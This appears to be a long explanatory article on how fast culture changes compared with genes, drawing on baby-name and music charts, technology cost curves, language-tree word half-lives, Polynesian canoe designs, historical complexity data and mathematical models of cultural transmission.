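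A steady trend doesn't have to come from selection, though. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* considers songs that become simpler and more predictable with each generation of singers. A biologist who saw such a trend in an animal would rightly suspect selection, because nothing else is likely to produce a systematic change in genes. But singers may simplify songs as they learn them, which is called guided variation if they do it on purpose. The music would then get simpler even if every song had the same number of successors. Yearly averages look the same in either case, so they can support the claim that something steers culture, but they can't show that it is selection.

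### Turnover without selection

In *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying*, Bentley, Lipo and colleagues (2007) offer a useful baseline model in which no song, name or breed of dog is better than any other. At each step, everyone either copies the choice of a randomly chosen person from the step before or, with a small probability *μ*, invents something new. Obscure inventions still keep becoming popular by luck and replacing old favourites.

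Their simulations gave a simple formula for the number of new entries in a chart at each step:

new entries = *y* × √*μ*

Here *y* is the length of the chart. If one choice in a hundred is an invention, a top 100 gets 100 × 0.1, or 10, new entries at each step. If four in a hundred are inventions, it gets 20. Population size does not appear in the formula, so charts in a small country and a large one should change equally fast. Bentley and colleagues found very regular turnover in American music, first names and dog breeds, as the model predicts.

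The formula is only approximate. *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models* (Evans and Giometto, 2011) tested the model with many more settings and found that population size does have a weak effect. In populations of 100,000 or more, the formula overestimated turnover by 7 to 18 per cent. It failed altogether when people changed their choices one at a time instead of all at once.

Fast turnover is therefore poor evidence of improvement. It is also poor evidence of trait change. As Leroi remarks, "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same." Ten new songs can enter the chart with the same chords as the ten they replace.

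But regular turnover does not show that people copy at random. Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, returned to first names and dog breeds, using the whole history of each to test whether its growth depended on how common it already was. Among 245 million Americans, names given to about one baby in 10,000 tended to grow by 1.4 per cent a year, while names given to more than one in 100 tended to shrink by 1.6 per cent. Random copying would almost never produce a pattern this strong (P < 0.0001), and names in France, Norway and the Netherlands behaved similarly.

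Registrations of the rarest dog breeds grew by an average of 16 per cent a year. Newberry and Plotkin reproduced the booms and busts of individual breeds by assuming that owners prefer new breeds and that the appeal of novelty declines by about 1 per cent a year.

Selection on names is real but slow. A name growing at 1.4 per cent a year needs about 50 years to double its share, which may be why a model without selection matched the turnover so well. Charts also leave out most of the evidence. O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, use Australian baby names to show that the most popular variants alone can give a misleading picture of how people copy. Bentley later used the model mainly to find exceptions to it. Acerbi and Bentley (2014), in *Biases in cultural transmission shape the turnover of popular traits*, looked for departures from its predictions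 in colour words, baby names and the listening habits of Last.fm users. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts show that cultural processes are accelerating* (2019) suggests that the turnover in music is not constant after all.

### The missing computers

Lambert's group had no suitable data on computers or mobile phones, which are probably what most people have in mind when they say culture changes quickly. Leroi told Inside Science that computers would "almost certainly" turn out to evolve very fast compared with organic traits.

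Most long records of how technologies improve track cost or performance. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly figures for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They measured progress by inflation-adjusted unit cost, which tended to fall by roughly the same percentage each year. Costs fell faster for computers than for beer, but both followed the same kind of exponential curve.

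Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a steady trend plus a random change. If the trend lowers the logarithm of the cost by 0.1 a year and the random change is typically 0.2 in either direction, the random change matters more in a single year. Over 25 years, however, the trend adds up to 2.5, while independent random changes add up to only about 1. Over long periods the total change therefore grows almost in proportion to time, whereas the change in Perreault's artefacts grew as t^0.40.

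The best-known case is Moore's law. In its original form, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) puts it, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and two years is 0.000002 million years, so the rate is about 347,000 darwins. A steady doubling has the same rate over any interval, while typical artefact rates fall as the interval grows, so the ratio between them keeps rising:

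| Interval | Typical artefact (darwins) | Two-year doubling (darwins) | Ratio | Change in artefact | Growth in transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 | 346,574 | 16 | 2.2% | 1.4-fold |
| 10 years | about 5,460 | 346,574 | 63 | 5.6% | 32-fold |
| 50 years | about 2,080 | 346,574 | 166 | 11% | 34-million-fold |

The artefact figures come from Perreault's fitted line. His fastest single rate, for metal points, was higher than the rate for transistors. But a point that kept lengthening at that rate would be almost 470 times as long after ten years, so the rate could not have lasted. Transistors are unusual for how long the doubling continued.

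The ratio of 166 between the rates for computers and arrowheads over 50 years overstates how much faster computers evolve, because the computer rate is based on a count of transistors instead of a length. If a flat chip stays the same size, doubling the number of transistors means shrinking the distance between them by a factor of about 1.4. Measured by that distance, the rate is about 173,000 darwins, and the ratio falls to 83.

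Most of the rest comes from choosing a trait that people were trying to push in one direction. Suppose that the average laptop shrank from 40 to 30 centimetres in width over 20 years. An archaeologist measuring the width would record about 14,400 darwins, while an engineer counting the transistors in the same laptops would record 347,000. A laptop has to fit a pair of hands, much as a jaw has to fit a skull, but its users don't mind how many transistors it has. The equivalent for an arrowhead might be how often it kills a deer, but archaeologists can't measure that from a stone, so we don't know how fast it changed.

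Cost is even less like a body part, because it can fall without any change to the product. A brewery that doubles its output may be able to sell the same beer for less. The unit being priced also changes. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from an early one, and that no single number captures a computer's performance. They included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which probably leaves out many that failed early.

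It is also unclear whether these rates depend on time or on effort. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost depends only on the date, while under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it depends on how many units people have produced so far. Nagy and colleagues tested each law by using data up to various past dates to forecast later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that Wright's law was only slightly better, and that when one law made a large error, the other usually did too.

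Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to separate because production has usually grown exponentially as well. If total production doubles every two years and cost halves every four, each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 29 per cent, and both laws fit perfectly. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) supports Moore's law, arguing that long-term improvement does not depend on measures of effort such as the number of patents. The two laws' predictions would differ if annual production stopped growing. An industry that had produced at a constant rate for ten years would need another ten to double its total, and then twenty more to double it again. Under Wright's law each doubling would still cut the cost by 29 per cent, so progress would slow, while under Moore's law the cost would keep halving every four years.

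## Rates inferred from language trees, canoe designs and histories of societies

Charts and price lists cover a century or two at most. To learn how fast words and customs changed before anyone recorded them, researchers compare societies that descend from a common ancestor and work backwards through the family tree.

### From a family tree to a half-life

The ordinary word for a dog is *Hund* in German, *chien* in French and *cane* in Italian. Linguists trace all three to one ancestral word, which makes them cognates. English *dog* and Spanish *perro* have other origins. The simplest explanation is that speakers replaced the old word twice, once on the branch leading to English and once on the branch leading to Spanish.

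Researchers need dates to turn such counts into a rate. Written records show roughly when Latin broke up into the Romance languages, and researchers use a few known dates like this to estimate the age of every other fork in the tree. Suppose the branches of a tree add up to 100,000 years, and speakers replaced the word for some meaning 30 times along them. The rate is 30 / 100,000, or 0.0003 replacements a year. Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the rate gives the half-life, the time over which a word has an even chance of surviving. Here it is about 2,300 years. In practice, researchers use a statistical model that also allows for hidden replacements, such as when speakers replace a word twice on the same branch.

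*Frequency of word-use predicts rates of lexical evolution throughout Indo-European history* (Pagel, Atkinson and Meade, 2007) estimated how often the words for 200 basic meanings were replaced in 87 languages. The fastest-changing, such as those for "dirty" and "guts", were replaced up to nine times per 10,000 years, a half-life of about 770 years. The slowest, such as those for "two" and "who", were replaced at most once in that time, and their half-lives can exceed 10,000 years. The half-lives of the slowest words are rough estimates, because when hardly any language has replaced a word, the data give little more than a minimum.

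Pagel and colleagues also checked how often people use each word in modern English, Spanish, Russian and Greek. Common words had lasted longer, and frequency accounted for about half of the variation in replacement rates. People copy a common word far more often than a rare one, so here fast copying goes with slow trait change, possibly because listeners quickly notice when someone gets a common word wrong.

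Pagel and Meade found in *The deep history of the number words* (2018) that Bantu and Austronesian languages, like Indo-European ones, replace their words for one to five exceptionally slowly. *The role of frequency of use in lexical change* reports only a weak tendency for common words to change less. It compares 1,147 pairs of Latin and Spanish words and 1,231 pairs from classical and modern Greek, and scores each pair on a six-point scale that runs from regular sound changes to borrowing from another language. The scale includes changes that a replacement rate ignores, so this weak tendency is compatible with the stronger link between frequency and replacement rate.

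### One word against one letter of DNA

A word with a half-life of 2,000 years has a one-in-eight chance of surviving 6,000 years, which is three half-lives. A site in human DNA, a single letter of the genetic code, mutates about 0.5 times per billion years. Its half-life is 0.693 divided by that rate, or nearly 1.4 billion years, which is about 700,000 times as long as the word's.

The mutation rate is about right. Geneticists who sequence the DNA of parents and children find roughly 1.2 new mutations per 100 million sites in each generation. At 25 to 30 years per generation, that is 0.40 to 0.48 mutations per site per billion years, which would make the ratio slightly larger.

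These mutations arise in individual children, whereas a word replacement involves a whole community. But for DNA that selection doesn't affect, the rate at which mutations arise in each child equals the rate at which they spread to the whole population. A population twice as large produces twice as many mutations, but each is half as likely to spread to everyone.

The bigger problem is the choice of unit. There is no biological or linguistic reason to match one word with one letter of DNA, and using a longer stretch of DNA gives a very different answer. The table shows the time over which each stretch has a 50% chance of remaining unchanged, assuming that every site mutates 0.5 times per billion years and selection has no effect.

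| Unit of DNA | Half-life | Compared with a 2,000-year word |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1.4 billion years | 700,000 times as long |
| A gene of 1,500 sites | 920,000 years | 460 times as long |
| A genome of 3 billion sites | 5.5 months | 4,300 times as short |

The cultural unit is just as arbitrary. A list of 200 such words has an even chance of losing at least one within ten years, so the genome changes about 22 times as fast as the list. Counting every shift in pronunciation as a change would raise the measured rate for words again.

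When Perreault compared the sizes of artefacts and animal bodies, artefacts changed only 2.7 times as fast over 20 years and 5.7 times as fast over 1,000. The ratio is so much smaller because body size can change without a new mutation at any particular site. Thousands of sites affect body size, and a population already contains different versions of many of them. Selection can make some versions more common within a few generations. Falconer's mice changed size in 23 generations, during which any given site in their DNA was very unlikely to mutate.

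Neither ratio is the true gap between the speeds of cultural and genetic change. Perreault's figures cover only size, and the figure of 700,000 depends on matching a whole word with a single letter of DNA. The second ratio makes culture look overwhelmingly fast, but it is very weak evidence of how quickly a population can adapt.

### Polynesian canoes

Different parts of a culture can also change at different speeds, and researchers can use canoes to compare those speeds without any dates. In 1908 the French philosopher Alain argued that a badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two and nobody copies it, so only seaworthy designs last. If he was right, selection should affect a hull differently from the carvings on it.

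Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, tested this on canoes from ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. Using descriptions that Haddon and Hornell had published in the 1930s, they recorded which of 134 features each group's canoes had. They classed 96 features as functional, such as the way builders attached the outrigger, and 38 as symbolic, such as painted paddles and carved figureheads.

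For each pair of island groups, the distance is the number of features found in only one group divided by the number found in at least one. Suppose two groups have 20 functional features between them and share 14. Their functional distance is 6 / 20, or 0.3. If they have 10 symbolic features between them and share 4, their symbolic distance is 6 / 10, or 0.6. Both kinds of feature have had the same time to diverge, so the larger distance suggests faster change.

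Symbolic features differed more than functional ones. An ordinary statistical test put the probability of getting this result by chance at about one in 76 million, but that test treats the 55 pairs as independent. They are not, because an unusual canoe in Tahiti affects all ten pairs that include Tahiti. Rogers and Ehrlich therefore randomly relabelled the features as functional or symbolic 10,000 times, and only 56 of the shuffles gave a difference as large as the real one. That is still good evidence of a difference, though much weaker than the first test gave.

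They concluded that selection had slowed the evolution of functional features by weeding out bad changes, which biologists call purifying selection. This is plausible because long voyages were dangerous, and some simulations put deaths at around half of those on board. But they had not predicted that functional features would change more slowly. Selection can also speed up change when new designs are better, and they would have taken a difference in either direction as a sign of selection.

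Even if selection did slow changes in hull design, it may have worked through people watching how different canoes performed and copying the better ones, as Shennan points out in *Canoes and cultural evolution*, a commentary published alongside the study. This could work far faster than waiting for the crews of bad canoes to drown, and the differences between islands' canoes would look the same in both cases. Shennan adds that the functional features might also have changed slowly because builders rarely tried anything new.

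Selection may also act on the symbolic features. *The cultural canoe*, a 2008 post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, compares them to a peacock's tail. A carving that marks someone as a group member can bring help from other members, so selection might favour symbols that quickly become distinctive. On this view, selection acts on both hulls and carvings, but in different ways.

The distances also depend on where the canoe builders lived and whom they met. Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, showed that social and ecological factors together explain the differences among canoes better than either does alone. Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009), in *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, found signs of cultural exchange between islands. If islanders borrowed one another's hull designs but kept their own carvings, hulls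 would appear to evolve slowly even if each community changed them often.

Still, a canoe's hull design may stay the same for centuries because it works and most changes to it are dangerous, so faster change is not necessarily a sign of success.

### Customs in Africa and the Pacific

In *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates in different world regions*, Currie and Mace (2014) asked whether the same kinds of custom change fastest in places with separate histories. They took 28 traits from the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of the world's societies, and placed them on language trees for 112 Bantu-speaking societies in Africa and 100 Austronesian-speaking societies in island southeast Asia and the Pacific. They calculated the smallest number of changes that could have produced the present pattern.

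Roofing materials changed only about five times on the Bantu tree and twice on the Austronesian one. Domestic organisation (the kinds of household people live in) changed at least 39 and 49 times. Across all 28 traits, the correlation between the two regions was 0.65, and it did not change when Currie and Mace allowed for missing data and for the number of categories the database uses for each trait.

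Traits tied to the physical environment, such as housing and farming, generally changed more slowly than social ones, such as inheritance rules and class divisions. This fits the canoe result. A leaking roof is an obvious failure, but a bad inheritance rule may take generations to do harm, and some family members may benefit from it. However, the distinction explained only 22 per cent of the remaining variation in the Bantu data and 40 per cent in the Austronesian data. Floor level is an odd case because it changed about twice among the Bantu societies but 24 times among the Austronesian ones, some of which build houses on high stilts and others at ground level.

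Currie and Mace calculated only relative rates. They did not calculate changes per century because the branches of the trees measured linguistic change instead of years, and the date of the Bantu expansion is uncertain. The counts also depend on the method. A second method, which allows for hidden changes, gave 112 changes in Austronesian domestic organisation instead of 49, but the two methods ranked the traits in almost the same order. Trees therefore seem much better for ranking customs by how fast they change than for measuring the speed of any one change.

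### What trees cannot show

In a tree model, each society inherits its culture from one ancestor, but people also borrow from their neighbours. According to *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, neither the structure nor the decoration of Oceanic canoes fits a genealogical pattern, although the region's languages are moderately tree-like.

Borrowing between societies can bias an estimated rate in either direction. A custom that spreads among closely related societies can look as if they all inherited it from an ancestor, which makes the estimate too low. Borrowing between societies on distant branches adds extra changes to the tree and raises the estimate. Currie and Mace argue that a small amount of borrowing is unlikely to have created the correlation between their two regions. They also point out that a borrowed custom is still a real change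 for the society that adopts it.

Errors in a language tree's dates affect every rate inferred from it. Estimates of when the Indo-European languages began to split range from about 6,000 to more than 8,000 years ago. If all the forks are a third younger than a tree assumes, a word's half-life of 3,000 years becomes 2,000, but the ranking of words by half-life stays the same.

Lost lineages are harder to correct for because most left no evidence, so rates inferred from trees describe change only among the survivors. If the communities that tried dangerous hulls died out before Haddon and Hornell could record their canoes, hull design looks more stable than it was. The rates also leave out customs that appeared and vanished between two forks in a tree.

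### How long complex societies took to develop

Archaeologists and historians can date some changes directly, without a tree. The Seshat databank records what they know about past societies at 100-year intervals, spanning up to 10,000 years. Wand and Hoyer used it in *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (2024) to estimate how long societies take to become complex. Their index of complexity combines nine characteristics, including population, layers of government, writing and money.

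Different regions became complex at very different dates. So Wand and Hoyer set year zero in each region to the first century in which its index passed a fixed threshold, and fitted one S-shaped curve to all the regions together:

complexity = *b* + *a* / (1 + exp(−*c*(*t* − *d*)))

Here *b* is the low plateau where the curve starts, *a* is the height of the rise, *c* is its steepness and *d* is the time of its midpoint. The rise took about 2,500 years, or roughly 100 human generations.

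Wand and Hoyer say this figure is only an order of magnitude. The curve approaches its plateaus but never reaches them, so the length of the climb depends on where the cut-offs are set, and cut-offs nearer the plateaus give about 4,000 years. Their first preprint (2022), which covered 18 areas, gave roughly 800 years. When they used the earlier centuries to predict roughly the last thousand years in each area, the curve scored 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

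The sample also has survivorship bias. It excludes 12 of the databank's 35 areas, including every area in Oceania and Australia, because they never passed the threshold. The remaining 23 show how long the climb took where it happened, but not how likely a society is to complete it.

Conquest or outside influence contributed to the growth in most of the areas, so the figure does not describe societies left to themselves, although a press summary, *Is there a typical rate of cultural evolution?* (2024), presents it that way. Political institutions lasted about 500 years on average, and no area completed its growth under one continuous set of them.

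The pace of change was also less even than the smooth curve suggests. Turchin and Gavrilets, in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, report that the Seshat data show long periods of apparent stability broken by rapid change. A region might remain stable for a thousand years and then transform within a century or two, so even its own average rate is a poor guide to how fast it can change at a given moment. Wand and Hoyer suspect that complexity has grown faster since the industrial revolution, but most of their data stop before 1850.

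## Mathematical models of why culture can be faster, and when it is not

Measurements show how fast culture has changed but rarely why, because several possible causes operate at once. In a model, researchers can change one cause and hold the rest fixed. Researchers adapted many early models of culture from population genetics (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, *Cultural evolutionary theory*, 2017), so one equation can often describe both genes and culture.

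### How long a variant takes to spread

Let *p* be the share of a population that has a certain variant, and *s* its advantage over the alternative per unit of time. The share then grows at this rate:

dp/dt = s p(1 − p)

Growth is slow at first because few people have the variant to pass on, and it slows again at the end because few people are left to acquire it. The equation describes growth in the share of people who have the variant, not change in the trait itself.

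The odds of having the variant, *p* / (1 − *p*), grow exponentially, and their natural logarithm rises by *s* in each unit of time. A population of 10,000 people carries 20,000 copies of each gene. If a gene variant spreads from one copy to all but one, the logarithm of the odds rises from −9.9 to 9.9, which takes 19.8 / *s* units of time.

| Variant | Advantage | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | 1% a generation | 1,980 generations (about 50,000 years) |
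| Gene | 5% a generation | about 400 generations (10,000 years) |
| First name | 1.4% a year | about 1,400 years |
| Popular technique | 0.5 a year | about 40 years |

A generation here is 25 years. The first name has the advantage that Newberry and Plotkin measured for rare names. The table holds that advantage constant as the name becomes common, although real names do not keep it. The technique's advantage of 0.5 means that while the technique is rare, each user wins over one new user every two years on average.

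If people copy the technique once a year, it spreads 1,250 times as fast as the gene with a 1 per cent advantage, because it goes through 25 rounds of copying in each human generation and its advantage in each round is 50 times as large. Not every cultural trait is copied that often or has that large an advantage. A custom that children learn only from their parents, and that gives its followers 1 per cent more children, would take 50,000 years to spread, the same as the gene.

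The equation assumes that the advantage stays constant, that everyone mixes freely, and that copying is perfect. It also leaves out luck, which matters a great deal while a variant is rare. *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* (Fogarty and Kandler, 2020) models a population in which one new learner at a time picks a role model, favouring people with the better variant. In a population of 1,000, its formula gives a single new variant with a 5 per cent advantage only about a 5 per cent chance of taking over. With a 50 per cent advantage, the chance is one in three. Most new variants with small advantages therefore die out, and the times in the table apply only to those that survive.

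### Who learns from whom

The size of a cultural variant's advantage depends partly on how people acquire the variant. *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, 1981) classifies the routes of transmission and develops a mathematical theory of their effects.

Vertical transmission, in which children learn from their parents, is the slowest form of cultural transmission. If children learn a farming method only from their parents, it can become more common only when the families that use it raise more children than others do, and each step takes a human generation. In an interview with Stanford Bio-X, Feldman called learning from parents "very conservative" in its rate of change, and gave religious attitudes and political preferences as examples.

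With oblique transmission, the advantage no longer depends on family size. A potter with two children can teach twenty pupils, so a popular method can gain users much faster than any family grows. But if the pupils wait 25 years before they teach anyone, copying goes through no more rounds per century than when parents teach their children.

Horizontal transmission can spread a behaviour in much less than a generation. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* gives the example of minnows, which learn to recognise predators from other minnows. Horizontal transmission can also spread harmful variants. Suppose that a habit spreads between friends at a rate of 0.5 a year, but its users have 10 per cent fewer children per generation, which lowers the rate by about 0.004 a year. The net rate is still 0.496, so the habit spreads almost as fast as a harmless one. A gene with the same effect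 on family size would normally disappear.

A cultural variant spreads fastest through one-to-many transmission, such as teaching or broadcasting. A teacher can teach 100 pupils a new spelling in an afternoon. The spread equation does not describe this well, because it assumes that everyone who has the variant is equally likely to pass it on. Mistakes also spread quickly this way, because no other version competes with the teacher's.

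### Changing, choosing and inventing

Selection cannot spread a variant that nobody has, however useful it would be, because *p* is zero and the equation gives no growth. Guided variation works even when *p* is zero, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed it as a separate force in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*.

Suppose that each year 5 per cent of the people who still use an old method work out a better one for themselves. The better method's share of the population, *p*, then grows by 0.05(1 − *p*) a year and reaches half in about 14 years. If people could only copy the method, with an advantage of 0.05 a year, it would take about 200 years to spread from one person in 20,000 to half the population. Guided variation avoids the slow start of copying, but only for improvements that many people can find alone, and few people could work out how to smelt iron by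 themselves.

Boyd and Richerson also studied biased copying, in which people prefer some role models to others. In Fogarty and Kandler's version, a role model's chance of being chosen is proportional to the benefit of that person's variant. If a better fishing hook is twice as beneficial as the old one and 10 per cent of people use it, about 18 per cent of the next learners will adopt it. If each round of learners replaces the last, the share reaches 64 per cent after four rounds, even if no one dies for lack of fish. However, learners must be able to see who catches more and recognise that the hook is the reason.

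New variants also arise more easily in culture. At a rate of 1.2 mutations per 100 million sites per generation, a mutation at one particular site would take about 4,200 generations, or some 100,000 years, to appear in a population of 10,000. That is twice as long as it would then take to spread with a 1 per cent advantage. The wait is much shorter if mutations at many sites would help, or if the population already contains a useful variant.

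According to Fogarty and Kandler, a variant that already exists when conditions change is much more likely to take over than one that a single person invents afterwards. In a population of 1,000, a variant with a 5 per cent advantage has about a 59 per cent chance of taking over if it had been drifting at random before the change, against 5 per cent if one person invents it afterwards. A single new invention would need to be about two and a half times as beneficial as the old way to have the same chance as the existing variant. But if twenty people independently invent the variant with the 5 per cent advantage, its chance rises to about 62 per cent. Much of culture's speed may therefore come from the number of people working on the same problem.

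### What slows culture down

Conformity, a disproportionate tendency to copy whatever is most common, can stop a good variant from spreading. Fogarty and Kandler model it by raising each variant's share to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, only 3.6 per cent of learners adopt a variant that 10 per cent of people use. If we combine this with the preference for the better fishing hook, the new hook declines whenever fewer than 20 per cent of people use it, even though it is twice as beneficial. Conformity would speed up the hook's spread once more than half of people used it, but it may never become that common.

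*The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes how conformity stabilises the foraging traditions of great tits, and notes that this stability can produce a "cultural inertia" that makes it harder to adapt when the environment changes. In Fogarty and Kandler's model, a new variant was most likely to take over after an environmental change if learners had preferred rare variants beforehand, because that preference kept more alternatives in circulation.

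Copying errors can also erase an advantage. If a fraction *e* of users lose the variant in each round, the equation becomes

dp/dt = s p(1 − p) − e p

The variant can spread only if *s* is larger than *e*, and its share then settles at 1 − *e*/*s*. If the error rate is 2 per cent, a variant with a 5 per cent advantage settles at 60 per cent of the population, and one with a 1 per cent advantage disappears. Genes are copied far more accurately. A gene of 1,500 sites mutates in only about one copy in 55,000 per generation, so selection can preserve a gene whose advantage would be much too small to preserve a story or a recipe that people often misremember.

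Improvements also usually get smaller. If each generation of builders closes a fifth of the remaining gap between their canoes and the best possible canoe, the first generation closes 20 per cent of the original gap and the tenth less than 3 per cent. Genes face diminishing returns too, but a system that improves quickly will reach them sooner.

Learning something for oneself takes time and energy, and copying others saves both. *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* gives the example of Pythagoras's theorem, which many people use correctly although few have ever proved it. However, being able to copy knowledge does not necessarily make a population better off.

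### Rogers' result

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species, the snerdwump, whose environment switches between two states. The right behaviour for the current state adds *b* to an animal's fitness and the wrong one subtracts *b*. Some snerdwumps find the right behaviour by trial and error, which reduces the benefit from *b* to *b*(1 − *c*). Others copy a random member of the previous generation.

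In each generation, there is a probability *u* of a disturbance, after which either state is equally likely. A copied behaviour may have passed through a long chain of copiers since somebody last tested it. If *q* is the share of copiers and *k* is the cost of copying, as a fraction of the benefit, then a copier's average benefit is

b(1 − k)(1 − q)(1 − u) / (1 − q(1 − u))

Suppose that trial and error uses up 30 per cent of the benefit *b*, copying uses up none, and *u* is 0.1, so that the environment switches every 20 generations on average. Trial and error always yields 0.7*b*. The first copier gets 0.9*b*, because nearly everyone available to copy has recently tested the behaviour. Copiers therefore have more offspring and become more common. They get 0.82*b* when half the population copies, and would get only 0.47*b* if 90 per cent did. The population settles at about 74 per cent copiers,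 where copiers and those who use trial and error both get 0.7*b*.

By then, natural selection has raised the frequency of social learning to 74 per cent, but average fitness is exactly what it was before anyone copied. Rogers assumed that cultural change is so much faster than genetic change that we can treat it as instantaneous, and even this speed didn't raise average fitness.

The model gives a condition for copying to evolve at all:

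(1 − u)(1 − k) > 1 − c

With the values above, *u* must be below 0.3, so the environment must switch less often than about once every seven generations. If it switches faster, what the previous generation learned is too often out of date, and trial and error does better.

Social learning also loses its advantage when the environment hardly ever changes, because innate behaviour then does just as well and avoids the fitness penalty of learning. Rogers does not put a number on this limit, but we can estimate it from the spread equation. A gene for the right behaviour with a 5 per cent advantage takes about 200 generations to go from one copy to half the population. If most animals behave wrongly for 200 generations after each switch in the environment, innate behaviour beats learning only when switches are more than about 1,300 generations apart, or 33,000 years for humans. In this example,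 social learning can outcompete both genes and trial and error when the environment switches between once every seven generations and once every 1,300. The exact limits depend on the penalties, and copying from peers can work in faster-changing environments because the information is more recent.

### How copying can raise average fitness

Rogers thought most people would agree that human culture is adaptive, and asked which feature missing from his model makes it so. His snerdwumps cannot choose successful individuals to copy, improve what they copy, or switch to trial and error when the information available to copy is poor.

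Suppose we allow only the last of these, so that every snerdwump copies first and experiments only if the copied behaviour fails. Everyone in the previous generation ended up with the right behaviour, so copying fails only when the environment has just switched, which happens in one generation out of 20. The average benefit is then (1 − 0.05 × 0.3)*b*, or 0.985*b*, instead of 0.7*b*. This assumes that a snerdwump can tell immediately, and without losing any benefit, that a behaviour has failed.

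Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, gave the species overlapping generations, in which only juveniles learn. This alone did not change Rogers' result. But when the right behaviour also improved survival, older animals became a better source of information, because more of those with the wrong behaviour had died. In one comparison, animals with the right behaviour had a 93 per cent chance of surviving each time step, and those with the wrong behaviour 85 per cent. If half of a group start out right, about 71 per cent of the survivors after ten steps will be right, provided the environment has not changed.

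Trial and error succeeded only half the time in that comparison, so without copying, about half of the population had the right behaviour. With copying, the share kept rising after each environmental change until everyone had the right behaviour. But recovery was slower immediately after the change, because 98 per cent of the population were copiers and few were trying anything new.

These replies show that copying can raise average fitness when something sorts good information from bad, but not that it always will. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes simulations in which selection favoured social learners most when agents had an intermediate capacity to represent their environment. Selection sometimes worked against social learners.

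### Genes and culture in one simulation

When genes and culture evolve in the same population, fast cultural adaptation can help genetic adaptation by keeping the population alive. Fogarty and Kandler simulated 1,000 people, one of whom had a protective custom, in an environment that suddenly became more deadly. In one example, their equations imply that the population stops shrinking once about 38 per cent of people have adopted the custom. Even a custom too weak to save the population could delay its extinction, giving a useful mutation more time to appear and spread.

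The same protection can slow genetic adaptation. If warm clothes remove 90 per cent of the harm from cold, a gene for cold tolerance that gave a 5 per cent advantage now gives 0.5 per cent and takes about 4,000 generations to spread instead of 400. Biologists call this the hiding effect. Culture can also make a gene advantageous, as dairying did for genes that let adults digest milk.

In *On Meme-Gene Coevolution*, Bull, Holland and Blackmore (2000) modeled what happens when culture keeps changing the conditions to which genes must adapt. They represented genes and culture as two strings of 64 switches. Each switch's contribution to the fitness of its own string depended on other switches in that string and on some in the other string, and the values of these contributions were random. In each step, the program flipped one switch and kept the change if it raised the fitness of that string.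 They then varied how many steps culture took for each genetic step.

When the two strings barely depended on each other, the difference in speed had no significant effect. With more dependence, the genes began to do worse when culture was still 30 times slower. When culture was ten times faster, genetic evolution had effectively stopped, and the most dependent genes did about as well as random ones. The cultural string kept changing, so each genetic improvement was soon out of date. Culture did better as it sped up to about 30 steps per genetic step, but gained nothing from going faster.

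In a second version, the program could block cultural changes that would harm the genes. When culture was fast, the genes gained a sustained benefit only if the program blocked more than about 70 per cent of such changes. At high rates of blocking, cultural evolution nearly stopped.

These thresholds come from a very abstract model. The two strings follow identical rules, so the results show how any fast-evolving partner affects a slower one, whether or not it represents culture. The model also doesn't let the genes respond by learning during a lifetime. *On the Baldwin Effect under Coevolution* (Bull, 2020) adds learning to the same kind of model and finds that the outcome depends on both the amount of learning and the relative rate of evolution. *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures* (Guttenberg and Rosa, 2021) also points out that adding random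 links automatically makes evolution harder. In reality, genes and culture might divide a task between them in a way that makes the task easier.

Marriott and Chebib (2016), in *Divergent Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, simulated more animal-like agents that moved between sites, gathered resources, and bred if they met a partner who was also spending time on breeding. Each agent's genome supplied its first set of daily plans, and the agent followed whichever plan it expected to yield the most resources for the least energy. In some runs, agents could also swap slightly altered copies of their plans.

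When agents swapped plans, the plans became much more efficient, mostly within the first 500 of 5,000 days. Swapping also removed breeding from many plans, because time spent on breeding brought in no resources. Of the agents that swapped plans, 36 per cent had children, compared with 54 per cent of the others. The population died out in 21 of 100 runs with swapping, and never without it.

Genetic evolution also appeared to slow down, but only when Marriott and Chebib measured it per day. Agents that swapped plans went through generations at about half the usual rate, but their genes changed slightly more per generation than other agents' genes. The conflict over breeding arises because the rule agents use to choose plans treats breeding as wasted energy. Real people often want children and can copy customs that help to raise them.

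Genes do not always fall behind fast-changing culture. Some linguists argue that language is a "moving target" that changes too quickly for genes to adapt. Azumagakito, Suzuki and Arita (2018), in *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity*, tested this by simulating 2,000 agents over 10,000 generations. Each agent had an innate language ability and could learn languages within a certain distance of it, but a wider range lowered the agent's fitness. Languages shifted towards the innate abilities of the agents that used them.

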